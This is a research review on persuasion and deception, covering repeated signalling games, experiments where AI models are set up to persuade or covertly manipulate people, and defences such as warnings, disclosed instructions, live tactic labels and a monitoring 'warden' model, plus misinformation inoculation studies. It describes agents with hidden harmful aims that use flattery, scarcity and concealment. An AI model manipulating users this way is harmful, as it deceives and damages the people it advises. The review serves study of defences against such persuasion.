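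| Round | Coarse receiver's estimate that the message is false | True chance that it is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | 33% | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 14% |
| 4 | 17% | 8% |
| 5 (counts five times) | 10% | 50% |

The coarse receiver is slightly too suspicious for four rounds and then far too trusting in the fifth, the one that matters. Under the game's rules, a sender who uses the tactic on this receiver earns about 4.4 points over the first five rounds, while one who lies in round 1 and is never believed again earns about 2.4. If the receiver knows about the tactic and treats the fifth message as a coin toss, the tactic earns at most 1.6, less than lying from the start.

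Ettinger and Jehiel also tried doubling the weight of round 5, which should have raised use of the tactic to 18%, and halving the share of truthful machines, which should have lowered it to about 7.5%. Neither change made much difference. In another version, they told receivers what the human senders wanted. People behaved much as before the first two times they played, and showed some learning only after that. Receivers who knew that a sender might be hostile apparently still didn't ask why a hostile sender would tell the truth four times.

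### Learning from a travel agent's reviews

In the hotel-review games, the messages are ordinary text and the same two players meet repeatedly. Apel, Erev and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Decisions in Language Based Persuasion Games*, paired people at random for ten trials. In each trial, an expert playing a travel agent saw seven reviews of a hotel with their scores and sent one to a decision-maker. The decision-maker saw the text without the score and chose between the hotel and staying at home. The expert gained whenever the decision-maker chose the hotel. Each choice of review affected both the current sale and the expert's reputation in later trials.

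In *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2023) replaced the human expert with 12 simple bots and released the game as a phone app. A hotel counted as good if its seven reviews averaged at least 8 out of 10, and about half the hotels did. Players scored a point for choosing a good hotel or avoiding a bad one, and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. To move on to the next bot, they needed 8 to 10 points in a ten-round game, depending on the bot. The data cover 87,204 decisions by the 245 people who beat all six bots they faced.

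The bots followed different rules, which a careful player could work out. A "greedy" bot always sent the best review. An "honest" one sent the best review for a good hotel and the worst for a bad hotel. Another sent the best review if the player had just accepted a hotel and an average one if the player had just refused. Players who work out these rules should trust the honest bot more and pay less attention to the greedy bot's praise, so improvement in this game means judging each bot better, which can involve more trust or less.

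Players made more correct choices in later games against the same bot. This is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because the researchers counted games backwards from each player's eventual win. The last game counted was therefore always a success, and players who gave up were left out. The median player needed 37 games to beat six bots, so any learning from the record was slow.

The study was designed to predict choices and did not test disclosure. Every player saw the results of past rounds, and none received a description of a bot's rule. The simulations offer indirect support for the idea that people learned during the game, because adding simulated players to the training data improved predictions about real people only when the simulated players got better with experience.

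In *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) used AI language models to generate artificial players for the same game. Data from models that saw only the last one or two turns predicted human choices less well than data from models that saw the whole history. People evidently react to how reliable earlier reviews were as well as to the tone of the current one. This result is also about prediction, because the amount of history shown to the human players did not vary.

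### Full histories and summary statistics

*GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), a set of games, comes closer to varying what the buyer can see. In its persuasion game, a seller knows whether a product is good or bad, and a buyer knows only how often products are good. The seller sends a message and the buyer decides whether to pay a fixed price. The seller profits from every sale. Each game lasts 20 rounds, with a new product in each round.

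Nobody should believe the seller in a single round, just as nobody should believe a prosecutor whom no rule binds, but over many rounds reputation can partly replace a binding commitment. Suppose half the products are good, the price is 1, and a good product is worth 1.25 and a bad one nothing. Buyers can then keep following the seller's recommendations as long as the record shows that the seller recommends all the good products and no more than a quarter of the bad ones. A visible record can therefore limit how often the seller lies without eliminating lies.

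GLEE has two kinds of buyer. A long-lived buyer plays all 20 rounds and sees the full history. A short-lived buyer plays one round, cares only about that round, and sees only how often earlier buyers bought and how often they bought a bad product. Most of the games were between AI models, using 13 models from 2024 and early 2025. The next table subtracts the published estimates for short-lived buyers from those for long-lived ones, so a positive number means that buyers with the full history did better.

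| Seller knows what a good product is worth to the buyer | Messages | Good products bought (points) | Bad products refused (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Simple yes/no signal | +5.7 | +0.7 |
| No | Simple yes/no signal | +7.7 | −6.8 |
| No | Free text | +10.2 | +6.6 |
| Yes | Free text | +11.1 | +10.0 |

Buyers with the full history bought more of the good products in all four conditions. They also refused more of the bad ones when sellers could write freely, but not when sellers could send only a simple signal. The published estimates have margins of about 2.5 points, so a difference of 0.7 means little. Free text made outcomes worse for both kinds of buyer, especially those with only summary figures. One plausible reason is that a full history, unlike two percentages, lets a buyer compare a seller's current wording with what that seller wrote about earlier products that turned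 out bad.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disclosure, because the two kinds of buyer differ in more than what they see. A long-lived buyer can punish the seller by refusing to buy now and benefit from better behaviour later, and a seller who expects this may lie less. The table doesn't show whether buyers spot more lies or sellers tell fewer.

People also played against AI models. On a scale where a baseline model scores 0, human buyers scored 54.8 and the best AI buyer scored 28.3. Human sellers also beat the best AI seller, by 20.5 to 6.3. These figures average over both kinds of buyer, so they don't show whether people make better use of a long record than of a short summary. Today's models are also much stronger than the ones tested.

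*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) reused 3,180 decisions by the human buyers, who had not been told that the seller was an AI. It compared how well language models predicted these decisions before and after the extra training that makes them follow instructions and give answers people approve of. The models without this training predicted better in 32 of 36 comparisons. In the first round of the multi-round games, before any history existed, the further-trained models did better. Shapira and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people start close to textbook behaviour, then reciprocate and retaliate as a record builds up. Like the hotel studies, the paper predicts behaviour without varying what buyers are allowed to know.

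### AI persuaders that lose their advantage

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured how persuasion changes as people get to know a persuader in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Their main study had 1,242 participants, of whom 888 took a quiz of ten two-option questions: 180 alone, 354 while chatting with a human persuader, and 354 while chatting with the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers gave the answer they argued for. On each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

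Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Claude raised this to 82.4% when it argued for the right answer and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders raised it to 78.0% and lowered it to 62.4%. Overall, quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for in 67.5% of cases, and the answer human persuaders argued for in 59.9%.

On the first question, Claude was about 13 points ahead of the humans. It then lost about one point per question, which leaves a lead of about 4 points by the tenth. The human persuaders' results did not change. In a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3 began about 7 points above the same human benchmark and lost 0.8 points per question, so it had no lead by the end. That comparison is weaker because the human figures came from the earlier study.

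Quiz takers may have learned something about the AI's method, or they may just have tired of it. Claude's messages averaged 70 words, against 14 for humans, and an AI grader found far more repeated rhetorical patterns in the models' messages than in people's. Ten rounds of such messages could be tiring. Repeated vocabulary is a poor explanation, though, because Claude reused only slightly more of its earlier words than the humans did, and the humans' reuse grew faster.

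Tiredness should also weaken good and bad advice about equally. Claude's arguments had raised accuracy by 12 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15 when it argued for the wrong one, so both kinds of advice had similar influence to lose. But agreement with Claude fell by 1.6 points per question when it argued for the wrong answer and by a statistically insignificant 0.45 when it argued for the right one. DeepSeek's figures were 1.3 and 0.4. People therefore seem more likely to have got better at noticing bad arguments than to have stopped reading.

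Liu and colleagues also compared agreement with persuaders before and after a quiz taker stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while the persuader argued for the wrong one. Agreement on other questions fell from 72.6% to 60.5% for Claude and from 67.0% to 57.4% for DeepSeek, but barely changed for human persuaders, from 60.0% to 59.1%. Some of the fall may have occurred because agreement with the models was declining over the quiz anyway. Still, the results suggest that people held a detected falsehood against the AI but not against the human.

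The AI's confident style may explain this difference. Claude used more words like "absolutely" and "completely", which accounted for a small part of its advantage. Earlier research cited by Liu and colleagues found that confident speakers gain credibility at first but can lose it when their claims prove false. The humans' effect also had less room to shrink, since their misleading arguments had initially lowered accuracy by only 8 points.

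On balance the evidence favours learning over boredom, but these analyses were exploratory, and it is unclear what people learned. They might have recognised a way of arguing, which would help them against the next AI persuader too, or they might only have concluded that this partner was unreliable. Researchers could test this by giving the same people a new persuader that uses the same method, then one that uses a different method, and measuring whether their resistance carries over to each.

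### Seeing a record and knowing what it means

A record of what a sender did doesn't explain why it worked. In Ettinger and Jehiel's game, a truthful machine and a sender about to lie have identical records after four rounds, so the receiver can't tell from the record which one she is facing. It would help her to know that some senders tell the truth early in order to lie in round 5. She could learn this from many other receivers' games, or someone could tell her.

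The receiver did know that human senders lie half the time. That figure was accurate, but it misled coarse receivers because it left out when senders lie. Axelrod's warning about opponents who are predictable while little is at stake also applies here.

Explaining the tactic to receivers also has limits. In the population in the table above, half of the fifth-round messages from senders with clean records are false. A coarse receiver loses an average of 2.05 of the 5 points at stake, while a receiver who knows the tactic chooses the midpoint and loses 1.25. But she also loses 1.25 to honest senders, to whom the coarse receiver loses only 0.05. She discounts every sender with a clean record because neither the message nor the record distinguishes honest senders from dishonest ones. In the hotel and quiz games, the messages contain clues, so an explanation could help more. Testing whether explicit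 warnings achieve this requires experiments that give them.

Senders can also anticipate what their record will show. In a laboratory financial market studied by Villeval and a co-author, reputation led senders to tell fewer lies that investors could detect afterwards and more that the senders could plausibly deny. It did not make them much more honest. Such senders can keep a clean record while still deceiving investors, and an investor who judges them by the lies on record will trust them too much.

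## Warning people about an AI persuader's methods

Players in the games above had to work out a sender's method from past rounds. In several experiments in 2026, researchers explained the method to people and measured whether this protected them from an AI persuader. An explanation could help many people, because few notice well-hidden persuasion on their own. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), AI models promoted certain products while hiding that they were doing so, and fewer than one in ten participants could identify those products.

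### A short written warning

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their views on a political topic, talked to an AI model for at least three exchanges, and gave their views again. The model was instructed to change their minds and argued against their starting position unless that was near the middle of the scale. Before the conversation, some participants, chosen at random, read a short warning that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may select information that favours one side.

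In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100, was the average of four ratings and a choice between two charities. The warning reduced the model's influence by 1.8 points. In the second experiment, 1,216 people talked to Grok 4.5 about one of 15 issues, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points, which just missed statistical significance. A longer version, which also said which side the model would argue for, reduced it by 3.5 points. Telling people the model's side had no measurable added benefit, but each estimate has a margin of error of more than 3 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest one.

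Across both experiments, warnings cut attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). In absolute terms the cut was 2.1 points, while people without a warning moved by about 8.4 points, which implies a cut of only about 25%. The figures differ because Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage for each topic and style of argument and then pooled the percentages, and they pooled the points separately. For example, if a warning removes 2 points out of 4 on one topic and 3 out of 14 on another, the average cut is 36%, but the total shift falls by only 28%. The 8.4 is also a very rough estimate, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3.

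Some of the change in the unwarned group's answers was probably not due to persuasion. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, and the model was usually pushing them in that direction. A warning can't stop this tendency, so it may have removed a larger share of the real persuasion than the percentage suggests.

Trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale relative to the unwarned group. The difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval rules out a fall of much more than 2 points, so the warning evidently didn't turn people against AI in general.

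### Publishing the persuader's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, went further and showed people the persuader's instructions. They had 1,500 British adults each talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. They chose policies on which people had been fairly easy to persuade in an earlier experiment. One group got no notice. A second saw a card and a banner identifying the chatbot as an AI. A third saw the same card, plus a statement that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, the text of those instructions, and a note on its use of facts and expert opinions. The instructions included an order to hide that aim.

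Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice, by 13.1 points with the AI label and by 6.3 points with the full disclosure. The AI label did not reduce the effect, even though nearly everyone who saw it remembered it. At least 98% of each group knew they had been talking to an AI, so the label added no new information. The European Union has required providers to give users this kind of notice since August 2026.

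People who saw the instructions said they had looked harder for flaws and argued back more in their heads. They weren't noticeably angrier and didn't leave sooner, and they wrote slightly more messages than the group with no notice. They thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and supported stronger penalties for it, so disclosure can do some damage to a persuader's reputation as well as its influence.

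The card combined the aim, the method and the order to conceal, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Together with Orchinik and Rand's result for the longer warning, its result suggests that people benefit mostly from learning that somebody has set the AI up to persuade them, and less from the details.

### Naming tactics during the conversation

A warning at the start leaves people to spot the tactics themselves. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat interface called DISARM that points out tactics as they appear. In their experiment, 488 Americans asked an AI agent for advice on a topic they were unsure about. The agent had a harmful hidden aim. If somebody asked about managing money, for example, the aim might be to nudge them towards high-risk decisions. The agent could use 17 tactics, including flattery, scarcity and appeals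 to authority.

Both groups talked to the same agent, but only one had DISARM. After the agent's third reply, a notice interrupted the conversation to warn that the agent could be manipulative, and a short tutorial followed. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply classified the pressure in it as emotional, cognitive or social. A user who clicked on the reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic, a sentence on how it might be influencing the user, and the hidden incentive it might serve. A summary in the style of a nutrition label counted the manipulative replies so far. An early version kept a detailed panel open beside the chat, but the people who tried it found it overwhelming and rarely used it.

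People without DISARM moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the harmful belief, while those with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Those with DISARM also rated the agent's intentions lower, at 3.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.0. They intended to follow its advice less too, though this difference was smaller.

Most DISARM users never confronted the agent. Smith and colleagues classified the 1,927 messages these users sent, and in about 40% the user carried on the conversation without resisting. In another 28% the user disputed the substance of the advice, for example by asking for citations or explaining why it didn't fit their situation. In 24% the user tried to steer the agent by asking for specifics or for the other side, or by refusing a suggestion. Users challenged the agent's motives in fewer than 5%. Those who sent more messages without resisting tended to move further towards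 the harmful belief, though this may only mean that people who are hard to persuade also argue more.

Before each reply, the agent planned which tactic to use, if any, and DISARM took its labels from that plan, which a defender wouldn't normally have. Smith and colleagues also had an AI model label the tactics from the text alone, but its labels hardly agreed with those of two human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. The 78% is therefore an estimate of what live labels could do if somebody already knew the agent's plan. No group received only the opening notice, so it's also unclear how much the labels themselves contributed.

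In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), a second AI model, the "warden", read the conversation without access to the persuader's plan and privately advised the user when it suspected manipulation. The 120 participants made four decisions with an AI adviser: whom to hire, which files to share, which business strategy to present and which fund to invest in. Manipulative advisers succeeded in 65.4% of cases without a warden and 30.4% with one, even though the warden was a weaker model than the adviser. Telling a user that something looks wrong may be easier than naming the exact tactic.

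### Learning how models are trained

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a more general kind of education. In their tutorial, LLMimic, which takes about 15 minutes, the player acts as a language model in training. The player predicts the next word in a text, imitates model answers to questions, and then chooses between two acceptable answers to earn a reward. Some examples involve persuasion, including one in which the player produces messages about losing weight that rely on logic and credibility. A control group watched a video about the history of AI.

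The 274 participants then met one of three AI persuaders. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one asked for money for no particular cause, and one recommended hotels, favouring certain "featured" ones. The payments were imaginary. The AIs persuaded 59.4% of the control group and 48.2% of the LLMimic group. That difference is only just statistically significant, and the effect isn't significant in any of the three scenarios alone. Players rated their knowledge of AI more highly afterwards, but these ratings didn't predict who resisted, so it's unclear why the tutorial worked.

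| Study | What people learned | Effect without it | Effect with it | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orchinik and Rand | That AI models can be set up to persuade | 8.4 points | About 2.1 points lower | 48% (pooled separately) |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot's aim and instructions | 12.6 points | 6.3 points | 50% |
| Smith and colleagues | Tactics and incentives, live | 15.3 points | 3.3 points | 78% |
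| Wachowiak and colleagues | A second AI's suspicions, live | 65.4% persuaded | 30.4% persuaded | 54% |
| Fan and colleagues | How a language model is trained | 59.4% persuaded | 48.2% persuaded | 19% |

The last column is a poor guide to which warning works best, because the persuaders differed so much. The DISARM agent and the manipulative advisers pushed people towards bad choices, and bad advice should be easier to reject once someone draws attention to it. The political chatbots argued about policies with reasonable arguments on both sides.

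### Forewarning before AI

Psychologists have studied *forewarning* since at least the early 1960s. It means telling people that someone will try to persuade them, with or without saying how. In a 1998 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many experiments), Benoit found that forewarning reduced persuasion across 12 studies, with an average correlation of 0.18, equivalent to a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations between warned and unwarned people. In the same units, the effect was 0.25 for the full disclosure in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment and 0.50 for DISARM. Warnings about AI persuaders therefore seem to work about as well as warnings about human ones did.

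*Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) reports two further meta-analyses, one of attitudes measured after the warning but before the appeal, and one of attitudes measured after both. Warnings made people more resistant once they had heard the appeal. Before the appeal, people held their position more firmly if the topic mattered to them and had immediate consequences, but otherwise moved *towards* the persuader's position. Wood and Quinn's explanation is that a warning makes people worry about looking gullible, and agreeing early means the appeal can't be what persuades them. In earlier experiments by Cialdini and colleagues, attitudes went back to where they had started if the researchers cancelled the appeal.

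Two of the theories that Wood and Quinn discuss could explain why telling people the direction of the argument added so little in Orchinik and Rand's second experiment. According to *reactance* theory, people resist because they resent a threat to their freedom to hold an opinion, so they need to know only that someone is trying to persuade them. The other theory is that a warning leads people to think up counterarguments. They can't do this in advance without knowing the persuader's position, but a chatbot's position becomes obvious within a message or two.

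We don't know how long the effects of these warnings last. Wood and Quinn included only warnings given within 15 minutes of the appeal, and the AI experiments measured effects in the same session. The effects may fade, as those of fraud warnings do, and people may stop noticing a banner they see every day. But even without a warning, Liu and colleagues' quiz takers became harder for the AI to persuade, so a warning might partly just speed up what people would have learned anyway.

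### The cost to honest persuaders

Resentment and prepared counterarguments make people resist good arguments as well as bad ones. The political experiments can't show whether people resisted good arguments, because questions about housing or the death penalty have no agreed right answer. A person whose opinion moved 6 points instead of 12 was harder to persuade, but not necessarily better informed.

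The warden experiment did include honest advisers, and people followed their good advice 8.6 percentage points less often when a warden was present. In the hiring task, the warden sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths for steering. In the investment task, it treated an honest adviser's interest in the best expected return as a possible sign of manipulation. The harm in the file-sharing task was less clear, because users who refused the honest adviser access to a folder often offered to paste in the relevant text instead.

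Whether such a warden is worth having depends on how common manipulative advisers are. It prevents 35.0 bad decisions in every 100 conversations with a manipulative adviser, and spoils 8.6 good ones in every 100 with an honest adviser. If a share *m* of advisers are manipulative, the two balance when

35.0*m* = 8.6(1 − *m*), which gives *m* ≈ 20%.

If fewer than one adviser in five is manipulative, the warden causes more mistakes than it prevents. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran simulations in which AI models played the users, and there the threshold was about 40%. The share of manipulative advisers among AI advisers in use today is probably well below both figures. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, and giving a malicious program access to one's files is much worse than hiring the second-best candidate.

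The LLMimic results are mixed on whether people became more selective or just more resistant in general. The share of people who paid fell about equally for the charity (from 75.9% to 69.2%) and for the agent with no cause (from 32.4% to 26.2%), which looks like general resistance. The amounts suggest that people became more selective. Averaged over everyone, including those who paid nothing, pledges to the charity rose from about $47 to $50, while payments to the other agent fell from about $20 to $11. But only 11 people in each group paid that agent anything, so a few unusual participants could have produced the difference.

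### Persuaders who know about the warning

None of the AI persuaders in these experiments was told that its target had been warned. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately withheld from their chatbot's server which notice a participant had seen, and the warden's advice was private. The persuaders could respond only to what users typed. The DISARM agent had instructions to back off when a user resisted, so part of the 12-point benefit may have come from that instruction. A more persistent agent might have changed some of those users' minds.

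In research on conflicts of interest, human advisers have had the chance to adapt to disclosure. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar and paid them for accuracy. Each estimator received a suggestion from an adviser, and some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. When the researchers disclosed this conflict, the advisers exaggerated more, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to compensate.

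Suppose the jar holds $10 (these figures are invented). Without disclosure, the adviser says $14, and the estimator takes off $1 to be safe and guesses $13. With disclosure, the adviser says $18, and the estimator, now more suspicious, takes off $3 but guesses $15, which is further from the true value.

Cain, in a dissertation also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers expect the estimator to discount their advice, so they inflate it to compensate. They also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) studied both mechanisms in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Estimators discount too little partly because of *anchoring*, the tendency for people's guesses to drift towards a number they have just considered, even an irrelevant one. In one demonstration that Cain describes,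 people's guesses at the year of Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe depended on the last three digits of their phone numbers.

Some disclosure experiments turn out differently. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that experiments with good results often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. The same criticism applies to some of the AI experiments. Few real campaigns would show voters a card admitting that their chatbot is instructed to hide its aim, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr themselves point out that such a disclosure is only as truthful as whoever writes it.

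It is hard to say how far the coin-jar result applies to AI. An operator could easily tell a chatbot to assume that its audience has read a warning and to push harder, or to admit its aim at the start so that it seems candid. But an adviser can raise a number without penalty, whereas readers may notice an exaggerated argument, especially if they are already looking for flaws. A persuader with a reputation to protect also has more to lose from exaggerating. Even so, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a later coin-jar experiment in which advisers did have reputations. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers have to compete for clients.

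## Teaching people manipulation techniques and phishing tricks

In the AI experiments, people received warnings about the AI just before or while they talked to it. People rarely get such a warning outside an experiment, so platforms, schools and employers teach common tricks in advance and hope that people will recognise one weeks later without help. Psychologists have tested this mostly on online misinformation, by asking people to judge posts and headlines. Employers have tested it on *phishing*, the use of fraudulent emails to get people to click a link or give up a password. The phishing studies are especially useful because a computer records what people actually do.

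### From McGuire's experiments to videos and games

In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire studied how to protect beliefs that people had never had to defend, such as the belief that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. People who had read only arguments for such a belief gave way easily to a later attack on it, while those who had read a few weak arguments against it, along with refutations, resisted much better.

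McGuire compared this to vaccination, in which a weakened virus prepares the body for a stronger one, and called it *inoculation*. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes its two parts as warning people that somebody may attack their belief and refuting the attack in advance. In an experiment on climate change, for example, researchers first told people that some political actors try to mislead the public, then gave them facts and arguments against the misleading claims they were about to see.

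A meta-analysis by Banas and Rains found that inoculation worked just as well against arguments its refutations had not covered, according to *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires*. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) gives the average effect as 0.43 standard deviations. But somebody still has to pick the belief and write the refutations before the false claims spread, which is impractical when the claims change every week.

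Researchers have therefore turned to the techniques that many false claims share. A *false dichotomy*, for example, presents two options as if there were no others, and someone who knows this can look for it in posts on any subject. Teaching such a technique publicises an adversary's method, whereas McGuire refuted only particular arguments.

The best-known example is *Bad News*, a free browser game that more than a million people have played. For about 15 minutes, the player runs a fake news business and tries to gain followers while staying credible. The game rewards six techniques: discrediting opponents, emotional language, polarisation, impersonation, conspiracy theories and trolling. It is meant to help players recognise these techniques when other people use them. The game could also train propagandists, but few would need it because the techniques are so old and simple.

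### Recognising a technique when asked

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made five videos of about 90 seconds, each about one manipulation technique. Each video warns viewers about the technique, explains what is wrong with it and gives a harmless example, such as a scene from the cartoon *Family Guy*. In six randomised studies, 6,464 people watched one of these videos or a neutral one, then rated ten invented social media posts. On average, half the posts used the technique and half made a similar point without it.

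The table shows how much better, in standard deviations, viewers of each video became at telling the two kinds of post apart. The sharing column is based on what people said they would share.

| Video | Recognising the technique | Deciding what to trust | Deciding what to share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
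| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The gains in recognition average about 0.5 standard deviations, which means a typical viewer did better than 69% of people who had watched a neutral video. The gains in trust and sharing average about 0.2, which puts the typical viewer ahead of 58%. The videos evidently improved recognition more than they changed what people trusted or shared. When the researchers repeated the emotional-language study a year later, all three gains were larger, but recognition still improved the most.

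In the field study, the researchers ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements, and about 967,000 people watched one. Within a day, the researchers showed some of these viewers a single headline, such as a claim that society must either improve education or deal with street crime, and asked them to pick the technique it used. They compared these answers with those of similar users who had not seen a video, with 22,632 answers in all. Viewers did better, but the standardised difference was only 0.09, or at most about 4.5 percentage points. This was just under the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth having.

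*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026), a later study on Instagram, found a much bigger gain. The researchers showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. Between one and ten days later, they asked some users whether a headline was an example of fearmongering or a false dilemma. Of those who had watched the video, 59.6% correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38.2% of a control group.

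The researchers put the question only to users who had watched at least half the video, about 12% of those it reached. If the other 88% learned nothing, the average gain per person reached was about 2.6 points, close to the YouTube result. About 1% of those invited to answer did so. Viewers who watched that much of an advertisement about manipulation were probably also more interested in the subject than the control group. The video covered only one of the two possible answers, so a viewer who vaguely remembered it could guess correctly without thinking about the headline.

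### Noticing a technique in a feed

In all these tests, participants were told to look for a technique. Someone scrolling through a feed gets no such prompt, and people often fail to apply what they learn in one setting to another, which psychologists call the *transfer problem*. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested for this problem in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, using the same emotional-language video.

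Four randomised experiments tested the inoculation video on 3,832 people using Yourfeed, a research site that imitates a social media feed. Participants scrolled, liked and shared as they normally would, and partway through they watched either that video or a neutral one. In two experiments the feed contained real tweets, and the video had essentially no effect on how people engaged with the emotional ones. In another, the feed contained invented posts that used five different manipulation techniques, and the video again did not reduce sharing of the emotional posts. It reduced sharing, by 0.16 standard deviations, only when the feed contained just emotionally manipulative posts and their neutral counterparts.

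The experiments with real tweets are weaker evidence against inoculation than they seem, because an emotional tweet may be honest and viewers may have had no reason to share it less. That objection doesn't apply to the invented posts, which the inoculation researchers wrote as clear examples of manipulation. Van der Linden and colleagues also object that a simulated feed doesn't show what people do on a real one. Wang and colleagues think a simulated feed is, if anything, an easier test for inoculation, because real feeds are more distracting.

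Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) measured sharing on Twitter/X in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*. They ran two advertising campaigns there, in 2021 and 2022, aimed at a list of 967,640 users. They showed half of the list a 30-second version of the emotional-language video and the other half a video about how children learn. Neither campaign meaningfully changed what people posted or retweeted.

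But the researchers estimate that only 7.5% of the users on the list may have seen the video, and they couldn't tell which ones. For privacy reasons, Twitter/X showed advertisements to only about 30% of the users on an uploaded list, and about a quarter of those were shown a video. In the first campaign, about 0.47% of the tweets with links pointed to an unreliable site. If the video had made its viewers post 10% fewer such links, the rate for the whole group would have fallen from 0.470% to about 0.466%. The difference between the two groups was slightly larger than that but in the opposite direction, presumably by chance. The researchers conclude that the campaigns provide very little evidence about whether the video works. They also found that they could get significant results in either direction by changing how many hours before and after the campaign they compared.

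### Better judgement or more distrust

Someone who rejects more false headlines after a lesson may have learned to recognise them, or may just be rejecting more headlines of every kind. Psychologists call the ability to tell true from false *discrimination*, and a general tendency to trust or distrust *response bias*. The table gives an invented example of each change.

| Reader | True headlines believed, out of 100 | False headlines believed, out of 100 | Mistakes in 1,000 headlines, 900 of them true |
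| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the lesson | 80 | 40 | 220 |
| Afterwards, if more distrustful | 60 | 20 | 380 |
| Afterwards, if better at discrimination | 80 | 20 | 200 |

Belief in false headlines halves in both cases, so a researcher who tested only false headlines would report the same success. But the more distrustful reader now also rejects twice as many true headlines. Most of the news people see is true, so this reader makes far more mistakes than before the lesson.

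Comparing belief in true headlines with belief in false ones helps, but it doesn't solve the problem completely. Take a very trusting reader who believes 95 of 100 true headlines and 71 of 100 false ones. If this reader simply becomes stricter, the usual model of such judgements predicts a fall to about 80 and 40. The gap grows from 24 to 40, even though the reader is no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Nearly all the true headlines were well above the reader's original low standard, so raising it makes the reader reject more false headlines than true ones. Researchers can avoid this error with *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) analysis, which covers every possible standard at once. It estimates the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen true headline as more reliable than a randomly chosen false one.

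Modirrousta-Galian and Higham applied this analysis to all the available data on *Bad News*. According to *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025), players in all but two cases had become more distrustful but no better at discrimination. In one of the reanalysed experiments, Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden had tested 1,216 players and reported that discernment improved by 0.10 standard deviations. In the reanalysis, the improvement was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, while distrust rose by 0.37.

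Neither of the two exceptions is convincing. In the first evaluation of the game, the true headlines were so well known that players gave them near-maximum ratings from the start. In the other, 1,002 Indian participants improved by 0.45. However, everyone saw the same headlines before the game and a different set after it, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated this experiment with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of them. Neither discrimination nor response bias changed measurably, although the sample was too small to detect an effect much below 0.3.

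Practice with feedback may help a little. In an experiment by Leder and colleagues with 2,558 people, distrust rose by 0.35 among those who only played *Bad News*, and their discrimination did not improve. Among those who also did exercises with feedback, distrust rose by only 0.16 and discrimination improved by 0.06.

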